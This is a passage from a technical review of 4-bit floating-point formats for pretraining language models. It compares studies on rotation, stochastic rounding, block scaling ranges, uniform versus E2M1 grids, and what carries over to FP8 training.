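| Forward and input gradient | 10–11% | 10–11% | 10–11% | 10–11% |
| All three | 26–27% | did not converge | did not converge | 8–9% |

The percentages are extra tokens relative to FP8. Converting the weight-gradient product to 4-bit caused most of the degradation, and a deterministic rotation was the only tested fix that restored stable training. With the rotation, each training step ran 20% faster than in FP8, but the extra tokens reduced the net speed-up to roughly 10%.

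The study attributes the failures to the extra error from randomness. This is plausible for stochastic rounding, which is noisier than rounding to the nearest value, but less plausible for random signs, which should cancel in the product just as the rotation does. An implementation error, such as giving the two inputs different signs, would also stop a model from converging. The study does not test which explanation is correct.

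A later AMD paper, *Training an MoE LLM in MXFP4* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), found that randomised rotation can work in MXFP4. It trained GPT-OSS-20B, a mixture-of-experts model, with random-sign rotation of the weight-gradient inputs and stochastic rounding of gradients. After 16,128 steps, or about 2.1 billion tokens, the validation loss was 3.342, compared with 3.328 in BF16. Adding a method that stops weights from switching back and forth between neighbouring 4-bit levels halved the gap.

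In a separate set of runs, rotation and stochastic rounding together lowered the loss from 3.438 to 3.390, closing about two thirds of the gap to BF16. Wang and colleagues did not test them separately. They also measured the error of single products on artificial data with outliers, where rotation improved the weight gradient by only about 0.2 decibels. Two other methods that improved such measurements or left them unchanged made training much worse, so this test is weak evidence of how much rotation helps training.

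The two AMD studies used different models and rotation sizes, rotated different products and treated the weights differently. The later study was also very short and simulated MXFP4 on older chips. The earlier study warns that a fix that works for one model, dataset or training method may not transfer to another. That warning should also apply to its rejection of random signs, since NVIDIA has used them in runs of up to 10 trillion tokens.

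### Loss spikes without rotation

NVFP4 has two levels of scaling, a 32-bit factor for the whole tensor and an E4M3 factor for each block of 16 values. An outlier can still cause trouble because the block factors have a limited range. If a block's largest value is less than about 1/459,000 of the tensor's largest value, the block's factor rounds to zero. The same limit applies to individual values in per-tensor FP8.

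Hu, Luschi and Balanca (2026), in *UE5M3 FP4 Block Scaling for Stable Language Model Pretraining*, tested block scaling factors with a wider range. Scaling factors are never negative, so UE5M3 uses the sign bit of E4M3 as a fifth exponent bit. This raises the largest factor from 448 to 61,440 and makes the smallest 256 times smaller. They trained an 8-billion-parameter hybrid model on 188.7 billion tokens, with one run per configuration. They emulated UE5M3 in software because Blackwell chips don't support it.

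| Run | Rotation | Final blocks in BF16 | Final loss relative to BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVFP4, NVIDIA's recipe | weight gradient | 8 | +3.6% |
| NVFP4, ablation | none | 0 | +7.8% |
| UE5M3, NVIDIA's settings | weight gradient | 8 | +1.1% |
| UE5M3, proposed recipe | none | 0 | +1.9% |

The NVFP4 ablation had repeated loss spikes. After step 2,500 it had 205 losses above 3, while the proposed UE5M3 recipe had none. The ablation lacked both rotation and the BF16 exemption for the final blocks, and the missing exemption is the likelier cause. NVIDIA's engineers found that training diverged with every linear layer in NVFP4, and Agrusa and colleagues saw the same even with rotation.

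The UE5M3 runs suggest that a wider range for the scaling factors can replace some of the other safeguards. Rotation may still be useful, since the run that used it had the lowest loss of any 4-bit run. The runs also stopped well before 300 billion tokens, where the 8-billion-parameter model of Agrusa and colleagues diverged.

### The Ling Team's objection

*Rethinking Shrinkage Bias in LLM FP4 Pretraining* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), from the Ling Team, which also developed Ling-1T, argues that E2M1 is the wrong grid for rotated values. The argument starts from the grid's uneven spacing.

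Consider the level 2, whose neighbours are 1.5 and 3. Rounding to the nearest level sends everything between 1.75 and 2.5 to 2. If values are spread evenly over that interval, their average is 2.125, so rounding to 2 produces an average error of −0.125. For a level q with neighbours q₋ and q₊, the average error is

(2q − q₋ − q₊) / 4

At 2 this gives (4 − 1.5 − 3)/4 = −0.125, and at 4 it gives (8 − 3 − 6)/4 = −0.25. The other levels between zero and the top of the range have no bias because the gaps on both sides are equal. A uniform 4-bit grid, such as INT4 or the format E1M2, has equal gaps everywhere. Zhao and colleagues call the effect shrinkage bias and argue that it accumulates, because each layer passes its slightly shrunken output to the next.

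The derivation covers only the values that round to level 2, so it does not show that rounding shrinks values overall. Between 2 and 3, values in the lower half of the gap round down and those in the upper half round up, so the errors cancel if the values are evenly spread. Net shrinkage requires values to become rarer towards the top of the range, so that more of them lie in the lower half of each gap. Real values do become rarer, especially after rotation, and most of the shrinkage then comes from the wide gap between 4 and 6. For normally distributed values cut off at two standard deviations and scaled so that this point is 6, a rough calculation gives a shrinkage of about 0.5% with E2M1 and almost none with a uniform grid.

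The residual stream should also limit the accumulation, because part of the signal bypasses each layer. The model can learn slightly larger weights to compensate for steady shrinkage.

The measurements of conversion error are more convincing. Zhao and colleagues took values from real training runs and compared the signal with the rounding error in decibels, where higher is better. The input to the output projection of the feed-forward layer, where SwiGLU's outliers appear, gave these results:

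| Grid | Before rotation | After rotation |
|---|---|---|
| E2M1 | 21.90 dB | 20.00 dB |
| Uniform (E1M2) | 19.94 dB | 23.19 dB |

Without rotation, E2M1 is better than the uniform grid because it can represent an outlier and some smaller values at once. Rotation removes most outliers and moves ordinary values into the middle and upper part of the range, which benefits the uniform grid because it has more levels there than E2M1. For the input to the first feed-forward projection, which has few outliers, rotation made almost no difference to either grid.

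Most of the decibel gap probably comes from the wide spacing, not the bias. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 decibels, the error has 1% of the signal's power, and a 0.5% shrinkage would contribute only about 0.0025% of the signal's power. Even without the bias, the wide spacing is a good reason to prefer a uniform grid to E2M1 after rotation.

### UFP4

The Ling Team's recipe, UFP4, uses a uniform grid, rotates the inputs of the forward, input-gradient and weight-gradient products in blocks of 16, and rounds only the gradients stochastically. The team compared it with an E2M1 recipe tuned by varying one setting at a time in 200-billion-token runs of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The best E2M1 version rotated only the inputs of the weight-gradient product. Rotating the inputs of the forward product was harmful, and rotating those of the input-gradient product made no difference at first but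 raised the loss later.

| Model | E2M1 loss above BF16 | UFP4 loss above BF16 |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, 1.5 billion parameters | 1.26% | 0.97% |
| Mixture of experts, 7.9 billion | 2.36% | 1.85% |
| Mixture of experts, 124 billion | 1.73% | 1.39% |

UFP4 closed about a fifth of the gap at each size. In an ablation with the uniform grid, rotating everywhere lowered the 1.5-billion-parameter model's loss by 0.6% after more than 100 billion tokens. The loss was 1.8920 without rotation, 1.8872 with rotation of the weight-gradient inputs, and 1.8808 with rotation everywhere. Rotating both backward products was worse (1.8891) than rotating the weight-gradient inputs alone, so the effects aren't additive, and differences of 0.002 may be noise.

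Current hardware limits the recipe's use. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips and AMD's MI350 series are built around E2M1, and the researchers tried to imitate a uniform grid by using only E2M1's evenly spaced levels up to 2, but failed. Rotation adds only 6–7% to conversion time when one piece of code does both.

*MixFP4* (2026) provides small-scale evidence in favor of uniform grids. Its method chooses between E2M1 and a uniform grid for each block. In a 114-million-parameter model trained on 2.5 billion tokens, NVIDIA's recipe, which includes rotation, was unstable, while the mixed version trained smoothly.

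### Where the studies disagree

The studies disagree mostly about which products to rotate. Every NVFP4 and MXFP4 study that tested rotation of the weight-gradient product on its own found that it helped, except for AMD's random-sign result. For the forward product, much of the conflict comes from the choice of grid. Rotation hurt with E2M1 in the tests by NVIDIA and the Ling Team, and helped with the uniform grid. Kim and colleagues rotated the forward product in E2M1 and still came close to BF16, but they used MXFP4, whose coarse scale factors and blocks of 32 leave more error for rotation to reduce. They also didn't train a version without forward rotation.

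It is unclear whether rotating the input-gradient product helps. The Ling Team found that rotating it in E2M1 raised the loss late in training, whereas Agrusa and colleagues rotated it as part of a change that lowered their loss. Agrusa and colleagues also trained a model 20 times larger, with larger rotation blocks and new random signs. The block size or the signs could matter, but no study has changed only one of them in a long run.

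### What carries over to FP8

Rotation helps 4-bit training mainly by preserving values that would otherwise be lost to an outlier as little as 24 times their size in the same block. E4M3 preserves such values without rotation, so this benefit does not carry over to FP8. The NVFP4 study provides indirect evidence. Its FP8 reference model trained on 10 trillion tokens without rotation, using E4M3, DeepSeek-style blocks, and BF16 in the first block and the last two. Its feed-forward layers use squared ReLU, which grows quadratically, as an aligned SwiGLU channel does. The run did not test per-tensor FP8, where outliers do more damage.

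The Ling Team's warning about uneven grids also applies to FP8, but more weakly. The shrinkage should be negligible, because it scales with the square of the relative gap and E4M3's gaps are four times narrower than E2M1's. It should therefore be roughly 16 times smaller, or about 0.03%.

The sensitive parts of the network also differ between the formats. In AMD's 8-billion-parameter model, converting the weight-gradient product to MXFP4 caused the largest slowdown. In FP8, the Ling Team found that errors in this product had a negligible effect, while DeepSeek's test run diverged when it used coarser blocks for the input-gradient product. Copying the 4-bit recipes to FP8 would therefore add rotation to the product that seems to need it least.

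The time to failure transfers better to FP8. The 8-billion-parameter NVFP4 run diverged after 300 billion tokens, about as long as Apertus lasted in per-tensor FP8, so a fair test of rotation in FP8 would have to run at least that long.
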